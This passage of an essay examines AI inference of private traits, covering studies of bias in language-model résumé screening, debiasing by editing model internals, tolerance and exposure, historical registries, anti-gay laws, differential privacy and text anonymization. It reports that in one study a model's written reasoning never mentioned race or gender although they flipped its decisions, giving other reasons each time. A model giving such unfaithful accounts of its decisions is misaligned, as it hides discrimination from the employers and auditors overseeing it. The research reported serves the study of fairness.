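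The economists Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen used differences in when places adopted these laws to estimate their effect on employment. They found that the laws reduced the share of young black men without college degrees who had a job by 3.4 percentage points. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in the data on the laws and found a similar drop in the same national survey, but no clear effect in a larger one. The evidence that hiding records changed who got a callback is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed who got a job.

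Strahilevitz warned of this kind of substitution in 2008, and the callback results support his case for giving employers accurate records. They don't give the same support to an employer who wants to infer what an applicant hasn't disclosed. Suppose 100 black men apply for jobs, 20 of them have a criminal record, and the employer rejects anyone he suspects of having one.

| What the employer goes by | Rejected, of 20 with a record | Rejected, of 80 without one |
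|---|---|---|
| A correct answer from each applicant | 20 | 0 |
| Race, so he rejects all of them | 20 | 80 |
| A model that is right 80% of the time for both groups | 16 | 16 |
| Nothing, because he obeys the law and doesn't guess | 0 | 0 |

Compared with guessing from race, using the model spares 64 men who have no record. The other 16 are still rejected, now because of what looks like a finding about each of them individually. Half of the men the model flags do have a record, so an employer has more reason to suspect these 16 than he had to suspect black applicants in general. They also can't deny having a record by leaving a box blank on a form, and they may never learn that they were suspected of having one.

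If an employer wouldn't have guessed without the model, using it does only harm, so its effect depends on what the employer would otherwise have done. The effect of hiding applicants' records also depends on how employers behave. Hiding records helps applicants if employers obey the rule against using race, but if they don't, it shifts the harm from men who have a record to men of the same race who don't.

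### Telling a model to ignore something

Employers increasingly leave the first round of decisions to software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face a class action over alleged discrimination, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

Software may be better than people at ignoring information. *Judge AI* (2026) gave language models a case from an earlier experiment with federal judges. The judges had been influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, which was legally irrelevant, but the models were not. But a model that ignores how sympathetic a defendant is may still respond to race.

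Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés and changed the names to suggest a black or white man or woman. They also told the models not to discriminate, using four different wordings, and in simple tests this nearly eliminated the differences between groups. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

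With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the same warnings. For one model, Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the statements about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but it remained after they deleted those statements.

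Asking the models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap in one setup, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10-percent instruction. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which changing the apparent race or gender had reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, and the model gave some other reason each time. An employer reviewing a record of the model's reasoning would find nothing suspicious.

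Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, applied a stricter test to two older models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They asked whether a model told to ignore race and gender gives the answer it would have given if it had never known them. Researchers can check this by giving the model a second prompt that omits race and gender, but they cannot remove that knowledge from a person and ask again.

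The researchers wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blind version that mentioned neither gender nor race. They measured how far a model's answer moved from its blind answer on a logarithmic scale where a move of 1 multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

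| What the researchers told the model | Average distance from the blind answer, Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only this redacted version, and forget the first | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. A large move doesn't always change the decision, since a model that was already almost certain to answer yes may just become more likely to. Still, the instruction to decide as if you didn't know, which came closest to describing what a use rule requires, did worst.

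The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, and the redacted version removed any that the researchers could detect. But telling the models to ignore race and gender also made both of them more likely to say yes in general. A model can therefore treat all groups alike and still decide differently from how it would have if it hadn't known. A court that compared acceptance rates would find nothing wrong, even though the models had not ignored race and gender.

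### Keeping the fact out

A company can instead give the decision to a copy of the model that has never seen the fact. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24 percent of cases and Qwen in 30 percent, and they mostly removed those details from the question first. Both usually accepted the copy's answer. When a model overruled the copy, the researchers could see that it had already received the unbiased answer, and no court will have that kind of evidence about Martin.

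But the models often failed to change "he" or "she" to "they," and less obvious clues are harder to remove. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites research in which models recovered applicants' ethnicity from anonymized résumés, mainly from the languages they listed. The models scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Karvonen and Marks found that models favored applicants who belonged to an alumni network of a historically black college, even without a name on the résumé. Priya's application might leave out her health but still mention that she raises money for a multiple sclerosis charity.

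Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to remove the model's sense of race and gender from the inside. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers ran it on many texts about black people and many about white people, and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which they call *u*, along which the model's numbers shift with race. They then changed each list of numbers *v* as follows:

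*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* is how far *v* lies along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white people average 3 and texts about black people average −1, the midpoint is 1, so the formula sets every applicant's value along that direction to 1 and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

This brought the gap in interview rates below 2.5 points in all their tests, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college clue, although the researchers had found the direction using texts unrelated to colleges. The models' scores on a standard test of knowledge fell only slightly, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

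Karvonen and Marks could edit only models whose internal numbers they could access, and they tested only for differences in treatment between black and white candidates and between men and women, not for disability. To protect Priya by the same method, somebody would first have to find a direction for illness in the model, and "ill" covers conditions as different as multiple sclerosis and depression. Whoever found that direction could also use it to identify which applicants the model represents as ill.

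### Checking the results

Software is also easier to audit than a manager. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The two applicants in each pair had the same education and work history but different names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among large American companies. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favored black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, and the other four showed no clear preference.

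Sending Martin 24,000 pairs of applications would not work, because he would notice. For the same reason, Acquisti and Fong had to spread theirs over thousands of employers. As a result, they could describe employers in general but could not say whether any particular one had discriminated.

An audit can still give the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues used a short, plain prompt, and Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that the same models might behave differently with a real company's instructions. *Beyond the Name* found that forcing a model to choose between two applicants can make it look biased when it isn't. In 41,717 such comparisons, one group appeared to be selected only 39 percent as often as another, far below the 80 percent minimum set by the four-fifths rule of thumb. The gap came from the test's format and the order of the applicants, so an auditor who trusted that figure would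 have wrongly accused the model of discrimination.

Even if a screening model is fair, it may produce only a shortlist. If Martin makes the final choice and has learned about Priya's illness from his own assistant, auditing the screening software won't reveal how he uses that information.

### Ignoring a probability

The judges and jurors learned inadmissible information from testimony, tapes and confessions, and the employers read an applicant's religion on his own profile. Martin has only a machine's inference that Priya is probably ill, and none of these experiments tested whether people can ignore an inference of that kind.

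People may find a probability easier to ignore because they can tell themselves it might be wrong, and the mock jurors of 1997 did set aside evidence they had reason to doubt. The settlement demands suggest the opposite, since they moved judges' awards even though a demand proves very little about what an injury is worth. Psychologists call this anchoring: people estimating something start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. Martin may read "80 percent likely," decide to be skeptical, and still end up at 50 percent, though without the assistant he would never have thought about her health.

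Some related evidence about machines comes from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which describes work by Kapetanovic and colleagues. Models grading other systems' answers drifted toward earlier scores they had been shown, even when instructed to disregard them. The paper also mentions a study in which models often ignored a wrong reference answer, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the form the information takes.

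Researchers could test whether managers can disregard health information by giving groups of them the same application with no mention of health, with a confirmed diagnosis, or with a model's estimate of a 20 or 80 percent chance of illness, and telling all of them to judge only the applicant's work. If the 20 percent estimate lowered the applicant's ratings nearly as much as a diagnosis did, people wrongly labeled by poor models would need protection as much as Priya does, and there would be many more of them.

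## Whether exposure makes a society more tolerant

Martin may be unable to disregard Priya's illness, but she would still be better off if he didn't mind it. Vaniver hopes exposure will make people more tolerant in this way once they see how common harmless secrets are. Vaniver's *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* attributes the growing acceptance of gay people partly to "increased knowledge and decreased privacy."

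### Gay Americans since the 1990s

The long trend supports Vaniver. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent of Americans in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022. Over roughly the same period, many more people learned that they knew somebody gay. The Pew Research Center put the share at 61 percent in 1993 and 87 percent in 2013.

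Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone proves little. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Gregory Herek and John Capitanio got better evidence about the cause by interviewing the same Americans twice, about a year apart. Heterosexuals who knew a gay person at the first interview had warmer attitudes toward gay men at the second. But people who started out with warmer attitudes were also more likely to report knowing a gay person later. The sociologist Daniel DellaPosta followed another group from 2006 to 2010 and found that those who had a gay acquaintance at the start moved further toward supporting same-sex marriage. So knowing a gay person probably did change minds, though by less than a simple comparison between people who do and don't know one suggests.

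By May 2026, however, support for same-sex marriage had fallen to 65 percent, and the share of Americans who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable had fallen to 62 percent, from 71 percent in 2022. Most of the decline came from Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 to 37 percent. Democrats' support stayed at 87 percent. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programs at the time.

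Gay people did not become less visible in those years. The share of adults who told Gallup that they were LGBTQ+ rose from 3.5 percent in 2012 to 9.3 percent in 2024. Attitudes toward transgender people are harder for Vaniver to explain. Pew found that 37 percent of Americans knew a transgender person in 2017 and 44 percent did in 2022. Yet the share who considered changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 22 to 5 percent.

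Vaniver could fairly reply that 65 percent is still far above 27 percent. But the reversal shows that acceptance can shrink while visibility grows, at least once a trait becomes a partisan issue.

### What contact does

Psychologists have studied a related idea, the contact hypothesis, since Gordon Allport proposed it in 1954. He thought that meeting members of another group would reduce prejudice if the two groups had equal status, worked together toward shared goals, and had the support of the authorities. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies and found that contact typically reduces prejudice. But few of those studies assigned people to contact at random, and unprejudiced people seek out more contact in the first place.

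The effect was smaller in later, stricter reviews. The last column below gives its size in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Evidence | Average reduction in prejudice |
|---|---|
| 515 studies of all kinds, reviewed in 2006 | 0.43 |
| 27 randomized experiments that measured attitudes at least a day later, reviewed in 2019 | 0.39 |
| The three of those 27 whose researchers had published their plan of analysis in advance | 0.02 |
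| 41 experiments registered in advance, reviewed in 2025 | 0.08 |

The two middle rows come from Paluck, Green and Green (2019), *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*. Nearly all of the 27 experiments they reviewed showed a shift toward tolerance, but the larger ones found weaker effects, as one would expect if small studies that found nothing went unpublished. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, avoided this problem by collecting the results of experiments that researchers had announced in advance. His estimated effect of 0.08 would raise the share of people giving a tolerant answer from 50 to about 54 percent.

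Lowe also found that contact improves attitudes toward the people someone meets more than toward the rest of their group. A man can become fond of his gay colleague and still dislike gay people in general. That would help the colleague, but Vaniver's argument depends on the goodwill spreading to the rest of the group.

There is little evidence on sensitive traits specifically. In the experiments Paluck and colleagues collected, contact reduced prejudice against people with disabilities the most, which is mildly encouraging for Priya. Only three of the 27 experiments concerned gay or transgender people. In one of those, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to voters' homes in Miami for conversations of about ten minutes, in which the voters talked about times others had judged them for being different. Prejudice against transgender people fell and stayed lower for at least three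 months. The conversations worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender, so the conversation itself seems to have mattered more than exposure to a transgender person.

A man who learns from a model that a stranger in his building is probably gay still hasn't met or talked to the stranger. The closest experiment to this is by the political scientist Ryan Enos, and Paluck and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because it lacked face-to-face interaction. Enos arranged for Spanish speakers to wait at commuter train stations used mostly by people who were not Hispanic. The commuters saw and heard them but didn't get to know them, and became more prejudiced.

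### Choosing whom to tell

The gay people behind the American trend mostly chose whom to tell, so the people who knew a gay person may have been more tolerant to begin with. Suppose a man has ten friends, two of whom would cut him off if they knew he was gay. He comes out only to the six he trusts, and all six take it well. A pollster would find that every friend who knows a gay person approves of gay people, and that the two who disapprove are among the four who don't know of any. AI inference can expose his orientation to all ten, including the two who would cut him off.

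Someone who comes out also shows trust in the listener and can answer questions. In Herek and Capitanio's survey, heterosexuals had warmer attitudes toward gay people if a gay person had told them directly than if they had found out some other way. Closeness may explain some of the difference, since close friends are more likely to be told, but learning from an AI inference involves neither closeness nor trust.

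De Jesus (2026), in *The right to come out includes the right not to*, describes how an ordinary workplace can take away an employee's choice about whom to come out to. An employee signs up for a company Pride event. An outside vendor stores the registration, somebody posts photos on LinkedIn, and an AI tool later connects these records with others. The employee may have been happy to attend but not want a relative or a future employer to know. De Jesus points out that people can be open with friends but not with family, so exposure can still harm someone who is already out.

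### Political opponents

Politics is a good test of whether people accept what they know to be common. Americans know without any help from AI that millions of people vote for the other party. Yet their average rating of the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, had fallen from 48 in the 1970s to 20, according to a 2020 review by Eli Finkel and colleagues.

In 2015 the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked about 1,000 Americans to choose between two high school students for a scholarship. The students' résumés differed in their grades and in a clue to either their party or their race, such as being president of the Young Republicans. About 80 percent of Democrats and Republicans chose the student from their own party. Even when the student from the other party had clearly better grades, most still chose their own party's student. Race mattered less, with black participants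 favoring the black student by 73 to 27 percent and white participants favoring the black student slightly.

Iyengar and Westwood attribute the contrast to social norms. Most Americans know that others will disapprove if they show racial prejudice, but few expect trouble for disliking Republicans or Democrats. If they are right, a norm against showing racial prejudice protects people in this setting even though their race is visible, and exposing someone's politics puts them at risk because no such norm exists for politics.

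Employers may act on politics too. Karen and Thomas Gift sent 1,200 résumés to employers in one very liberal and one very conservative American county. Applicants who had worked for the locally unpopular party got fewer callbacks than applicants whose résumés showed no party. Those who belonged to the popular party gained no clear advantage, so most applicants would have done best to leave their party off their résumés.

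Part of the hostility between parties rests on mistaken beliefs. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found that Americans thought that 32 percent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual (the true figure was about 6 percent) and that 38 percent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year (about 2 percent did). If a model reveals only someone's party, people may fill in the rest from these misconceptions. Knowing more about the person might help, depending on what they learn. Erik Santoro and David Broockman paired supporters of opposing parties for video calls. Pairs who described their perfect day liked the other side much more afterward, though the effect had mostly gone three months later. Discussing political disagreements did not have the same benefit.

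### Which illnesses lost their stigma

In 1961, 90 percent of the doctors in an American survey preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97 percent preferred to tell them. Patients also began to speak about cancer more openly. But treatment had improved too, so a diagnosis seemed less likely to mean death, and the new openness may have been as much a result of changing attitudes toward cancer as a cause of them.

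Mental illness allows a better comparison because researchers have asked Americans the same questions about it for decades. Bernice Pescosolido and colleagues gave people short descriptions of a person with symptoms of a mental illness, without naming the illness, and asked how they felt about that person.

| Symptoms described | Change in attitudes |
|---|---|
| Depression | The share unwilling to work closely with the person fell by 18 percentage points from 2006 to 2018 |
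| Schizophrenia | The share who thought the person likely to be violent rose by about 16 points from 1996 to 2018 |
| Alcohol dependence | The share who blamed bad character rose by about 18 points from 1996 to 2018 |

How common a condition is can't explain this pattern. Schizophrenia is rare, but alcohol problems are at least as common in the United States as depression, and most people know somebody who has them. Learning that an illness is medical is also not enough to make people more tolerant. In an earlier study, the same group found that between 1996 and 2006 Americans became more likely to see these conditions as disorders of the brain and to favor treatment, but no more willing to live near or work with the people the study described.

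Fear and blame explain the differences better. People tend to see someone with depression as suffering, someone with schizophrenia as dangerous, and someone who drinks as responsible for it. Blame also explains why lung cancer, which people associate with smoking, attracted more stigma than breast or bowel cancer in a British survey. So a model that identifies a man to his neighbors as having schizophrenia would expose him to a fear that more than 20 years of public discussion failed to reduce.

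Few people fear someone with multiple sclerosis or blame them for having it. Priya's difficulty is that Martin worries about sick leave, which he could do even if he felt only sympathy for her.

### Faults that many people share

People judge common behavior more gently. In nine experiments, Björn Lindström and colleagues had participants watch others act generously or selfishly, and varied how many acted each way. Participants judged selfishness as less wrong, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common. If that carried over to real life, exposing everybody's faults at once might make people more lenient about all of them.

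Marijuana fits the prediction. In 1987 Douglas Ginsburg withdrew as a nominee for the U.S. Supreme Court after admitting that he had smoked it. Barack Obama admitted smoking it before he ran for president, and he won. Between 1969 and 2021, the share of Americans who told Gallup they had tried marijuana rose from 4 to 49 percent, and support for legalizing it rose from 12 to 68 percent. But this change is mostly acceptance rather than tolerance, because people stopped thinking that smoking marijuana was very wrong.

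People can only forgive a fault they still condemn, so infidelity is an obvious test of whether exposure leads to forgiveness. In large American surveys, about one in five men and one in eight women who have ever been married admit to it. In 2015 hackers published data from more than 30 million accounts at Ashley Madison, a website for people looking for affairs. Anyone could search for a husband or a colleague. Blackmailers wrote to users, and a pastor in New Orleans killed himself. If mass exposure led to forgiveness, one would expect some sign of it after this leak. But fewer than one in ten Americans told Gallup that affairs were morally acceptable, both before the leak and in the years after it. That question doesn't measure forgiveness directly, and many of the accounts were fake or idle, but nothing suggests that users' spouses found comfort in learning how many other people had accounts.

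Criminal records have been common and easy to look up for decades. Sarah Shannon and colleagues estimated that by 2010 about 8 percent of American adults, and a third of black men, had a felony conviction. Agan and Starr found that employers in New Jersey and New York still strongly preferred applicants without one. This may be because few of the people who do the hiring have a conviction themselves.

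### When people misjudge one another

Exposure might still work in another way if people are already more tolerant than they appear. When people hide what they want because they expect others to disapprove, the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable until they collapsed in 1989.

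Suppose ten colleagues all privately see nothing wrong with being gay. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will say so once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. Now suppose the second colleague waits for two people instead of one. The first speaks, but the other nine stay silent and go on believing that their colleagues are intolerant. A little information about what the others think could lead all of them to speak.

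Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this with 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Most of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed, and the average guess was 63 percent. The researchers told half of the men the true figure, then let all of them choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives.

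This is some of the best evidence that a society can become more tolerant by learning about itself. But the men learned only a percentage, and nobody found out what any particular man thought. The survey worked because each man could answer without his neighbors knowing what he said.

Learning what others think can also make people more willing to express intolerance they had been hiding. Before the 2016 presidential election, Bursztyn and two other colleagues offered people in strongly Republican states the chance to have a donation made to an anti-immigration group. Normally, 54 percent agreed if the choice was private, but only 34 percent did if others might learn of it. The gap disappeared among people who had just read that Donald Trump was certain to win their state.

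### How visibility can hide what people value

Inference would expose people one by one, and they can respond by changing their behavior. *Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) models mathematically what happens when they do. In the model, each person decides how far to follow a norm. She has a private motivation to follow it (*v*) and cares how much it is really worth to people (*θ*). She also cares about her reputation, with strength *μ*, and this concern counts for more when her behavior is more visible (*x*).

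The others can't see a person's motives. They see what she does, compare it with the average, and give her some credit for doing more. Call the credit for each extra unit *ξ*. In a simplified version where everyone cares equally about reputation and knows how much they value the norm, the average level of compliance, *a*, is

*a* = *v* + *θ* + *xξμ*

where *v* is now the average motivation. More visibility means more compliance, which is why shaming people is such a cheap way to make them behave. The trouble starts when a lawmaker wants to know whether people still value the norm. She can observe *a* but has to work back to *θ*, and she doesn't know exactly how much people fear for their reputations.

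Suppose *v* is 2, *ξ* is one half, and the norm is really worth 2. People's concern for reputation is 6, but the lawmaker assumes it is 4.

| Visibility (*x*) | What people do (*a*) | What the lawmaker thinks the norm is worth (the truth is 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 |

She judges people's support for the norm correctly when there is no visibility, but when there is a lot, she sees everybody obeying and concludes that they value a norm most of them would happily drop. If people cared less about reputation than she supposed, she would underestimate their support instead. The model predicts that her errors grow with visibility, but not which way she will err.

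Ali and Bénabou note that homosexuality, divorce and living together unmarried went from intensely stigmatized to broadly acceptable, and they warn that such shifts stay hidden when people are too afraid of stigma to act on what they think. They expect norms to adapt slowly in small villages and other places with little privacy. In their model, the best policy allows some visibility because it makes people behave better, but less than a lawmaker would choose if she could see people's values directly. They find that a society whose values are changing fast should generally have more privacy than one whose values are stable.

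The model adds to the case against Vaniver's advice to behave as if watched. In the model, people change their behavior because they believe they are being watched, so they would conform even if nobody ever ran the software.

The model may not apply to a machine that could see motives. In the model, people conform partly to look better than they are, and they would conform less if others could see their motives directly, because conforming would no longer improve their image. A perfect mind reader might therefore let everyone act as they liked. Real AI systems infer traits from purchases, posts and calendars, which people can change, so the pressure to conform remains. A man who fears that what he reads will mark him as gay, for example, can stop reading it.

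### Records that outlast a government

In the examples so far, the worst anyone has done with the knowledge is to disapprove, blackmail or refuse a job. Knowledge about people can also be used to kill them, as it was in the Netherlands under German occupation. Up to 75 percent of the country's 140,000 Jews did not survive the occupation, compared with about 40 percent in Belgium and a quarter in France, according to *General Introduction Part II*, teaching material from the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure.

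Dutch population registers recorded people's religion before the war, when having it on record did them little harm. In January 1941 the German occupiers ordered Jews to register, and about 160,000 people did, including people with only one Jewish grandparent. According to Consider the Source NY, a teaching website, the civil servant J. L. Lentz developed an extensive population registry and a system of identity cards. Officials also had "dot maps" showing how many Jews lived in each district, which helped the Germans find and deport them in 1942.

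Historians disagree about how much registration records mattered in the persecution of Jews. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, notes that many consider registration an essential step, often citing the Netherlands, and contrasts this with the weaker claim that it was only a useful aid. Hans Blom gives great weight to the thoroughness of the Dutch bureaucracy and to identity cards that were hard to forge. But resistance also organized earlier in Belgium and France, and the Vichy government protected French-born Jews more than immigrants, so records can't explain the whole difference between the 75 percent of Jews killed in the Netherlands and the 25 percent killed in France.

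In March 1943 a Dutch resistance group bombed the Amsterdam registry office to destroy its files. The attack only partly succeeded, but it probably saved many people. The Germans executed 12 of those involved. One was the artist Willem Arondéus, whose last message was "Tell people that homosexuals are not cowards." He had lived openly as a gay man before the war.

Gay men in Germany had become visible before the Nazis took power. Berlin in the 1920s had gay bars, magazines and a movement for legal reform, while the police kept lists of men they suspected of being gay. After 1933 the Nazis used such lists, and courts convicted about 50,000 men of homosexuality. A man's friends may have accepted him completely in 1928, but they had no control over the police lists.

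### Where being gay is a crime

More than 90 countries had laws against gay sex at the start of this century, and the number fell to 63 before it began to rise again, as Stewart (2026) reports in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*. Burkina Faso and Mali recently passed such laws, and Niger followed in June 2026. ILGA World, an international federation of gay and transgender groups, also reports in *Pride Month* (2026) that Senegal tightened its law, setting off arrests and violence across the country.

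People suspected of being gay can be killed even if the suspicion is wrong. In October 2026, two men who were suspected of being gay were murdered within days of each other in Bamako, Mali's capital. *Mali* (Manoël-Florisse, 2026) reports that a week later a court convicted two other men of "unnatural" acts and sentenced them to a year in prison each, in the first such case under the new law.

The law can change after people have revealed something they can't take back. A court in Trinidad and Tobago struck down the country's ban on gay sex in 2018, and a higher court restored it in 2025. On November 10, 2026, the Privy Council in London, the country's final court of appeal, struck it down again. Human Rights Watch's *Trinidad and Tobago* (2026) calls this the Privy Council's first ruling on whether such laws are constitutional. A man who came out in 2019 because gay sex had become legal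 would have been a potential criminal for more than a year after the ban was restored, and he could not have made the people he had told forget that he was gay.

### The conditions under which exposure has helped

Gay Americans gained from visibility under fairly favorable conditions. Most came out to people they knew, and could stop if the first few reacted badly. Many of their friends were less hostile than they feared, and fewer and fewer people thought being gay hurt anyone. The law was far from friendly, but by the 1990s many states no longer treated gay sex as a crime, and in the rest the police rarely made arrests for it in private homes. Even so, support for same-sex marriage took 26 years to rise from 27 to 71 percent.

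Several of these conditions are missing for the other traits. People often think that their opponents' votes hurt someone. Neighbors fear schizophrenia, and spouses have a real grievance about an affair. In Mali a gay man may have tolerant friends, but he can't rely on the police to protect him from anyone else.

Gay people took the largest risks where they already had some safety, and their openness then helped to win more. A model that exposes everyone at once puts people at risk before they have that safety, including people in places where they may never have it. That seems a good reason to change the law and protect people's jobs before relying on exposure to change minds.

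A society can get some of the benefit of exposure without exposing anyone. Bursztyn and colleagues changed what Saudi men did by reporting one number from an anonymous survey. Martin's company could similarly tell him how many of his colleagues do their jobs well with a chronic illness, without naming them.

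## Whether technical limits can prevent inference

Even a count of how many staff at Martin's company have a chronic illness could reveal Priya's illness to him. If the company had hired her after all, and the count was 12 the week before she started and 13 the week after, he could infer that she was the additional person. Engineers have defenses for published numbers like these, for the text people write, and for the models that read that text.

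### Published statistics

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, adds randomness to an answer so that one person's data hardly affects it. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it with an inequality:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Here *D* is a database with one row per person, and *D*′ is the same database with one person's row added or removed. *M* is the partly random procedure that turns a database into a published answer. *S* is any set of possible answers, such as "13 or more," and Pr is the probability that the answer falls in that set. The number e is about 2.718. The publisher chooses *ε* (epsilon), and the smaller it is, the less any one row can change the probability of any answer.

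With an *ε* of 0.1, e^*ε* is about 1.11. If the company has a 40 percent chance of publishing "13 or more" without Priya's row, it has at most a 44 percent chance with her row, so Martin learns very little from seeing a 13. With an *ε* of 1, a 20 percent chance could rise to 54 percent, and he would learn a good deal.

One old way to add the randomness is to have each employee toss a coin in private. On heads she answers truthfully. On tails she tosses again, and says yes for heads and no for tails. An ill employee then says yes 75 percent of the time and a healthy one 25 percent, a ratio of three, which corresponds to an *ε* of about 1.1. If 30 percent of 1,000 employees say yes, the company can estimate that about 10 percent are ill, with a typical error of 3 percentage points. With 20 employees the typical error is about 20 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

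Each answer also weakens privacy, because its *ε* adds to the total. Dwork calls the choice of *ε* "a social question," since it depends on how much exposure people should have to tolerate over a lifetime in many databases. In return, they get an unusually strong guarantee that applies no matter what else whoever sees the answers knows, including anything published later.

But the guarantee covers only the effects of taking part. Dwork's example is Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They would have risen whether or not she had joined the study. Differential privacy hides whether Mary took part, but it can't hide what the study implies about her, because finding out that smoking causes cancer was the purpose of the study. (Mary may also benefit, if the finding persuades her to quit.)

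If Target had let its analysts query the baby-shower registry only through such a system, they could not have used the answers to find out whether a particular woman had registered. But Pole could still have learned that pregnant women buy unscented lotion, because that pattern doesn't depend on any one woman. He could then have applied it to a shopper who had never registered.

This point was central to a dispute over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau planned to switch to differential privacy because its older method had proved roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses. Critics tested the new system by predicting the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses, much as the CFPB had done with Ally's borrowers. The predictions were as accurate with the protected data as with the old data, which the critics took as a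 sign that the protection was incomplete.

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues replied that the system had worked as it should. A voter's predicted ethnicity can change if she moves across the country or changes her name, so they regard the prediction as a general fact about names and places. They wrote that to call it a privacy violation is "to define science to be a privacy attack."

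They are right about what the method promises. But a borrower may not care about the distinction if a lender turns her down because of her surname. And Martin's assistant can guess Priya's illness even if she isn't in any database. It learned from medical writing what numb hands can mean, and it got the rest of the information from her own messages.

### Rewriting a person's own words

Priya could have tried to remove the clues from her messages before sending them. Standard anonymization software looks only for names, dates and addresses. Newer tools use one model to guess things about the writer and another to edit the text behind those guesses, repeating the process until few guesses remain.

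To find out what her private text reveals, a user usually has to send it to an AI company. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) avoids this with a small model that runs on the user's own device. During training, the model generated eight versions of each text and was rewarded for versions that kept the meaning but gave a guesser few clues. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first identifies what the writer is trying to communicate, then removes only the clues that don't serve that purpose.

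Both groups then had a stronger model guess eight traits from the rewritten texts: age, gender, education, income, occupation, location, birthplace and relationship status.

| Tool and setting | Correct guesses before | Correct guesses after | Meaning kept (1 = all of it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, balanced | 62% | 26% | 0.61 |
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, most private | 62% | 20% | 0.42 |
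| The same, on texts with subtler clues | 78% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Shen and colleagues, on Reddit-style posts | 65% | 35% | 0.96 |

The groups used different texts and different models as judges, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the trade-off between privacy and keeping the original content is clear enough. Even in the most private settings, the rewritten texts scored about 0.95 or higher for readability, so a reader couldn't tell how much of the original was missing.

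Some traits were much easier to hide than others. In the most private setting, correct guesses about location fell from 47 to 5 percent, but correct guesses about income fell only from 56 to 54 percent. With Shen and colleagues' tool, the guesser still got gender right 73 percent of the time. A guesser choosing between only two or three possible answers will often be right by luck, even if the text contains no clues.

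The eight traits don't include health, politics or sexuality. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh say that protecting health or politics would require retraining their model, and that nobody should treat its output as a guarantee of anonymity. Sometimes the sensitive trait can't be edited out because it is the reason for writing, as when a woman asks a forum how to tell her boss that she has multiple sclerosis.

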